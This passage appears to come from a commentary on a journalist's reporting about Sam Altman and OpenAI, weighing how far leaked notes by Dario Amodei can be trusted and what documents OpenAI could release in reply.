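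Farrow was wary of rivals using the press. He told The Verge that Musk and his associates seemed to be pushing dossiers on Altman that amounted to nothing, and he did not treat Anthropic as the honest alternative, since he thought the whole industry was racing and weakening its safety commitments. His wariness makes it less likely that he accepted the documents uncritically, but we still don't know what he was not given.

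If a selection from Amodei's notes is misleading, OpenAI could correct part of it. The company doesn't have the notes, but it has the Microsoft contract and its executives' emails from those years, and it published old emails when Musk sued. It could release the 2019 correspondence about the merger provision, which might show whether Altman had noticed it before Amodei read it aloud to him.
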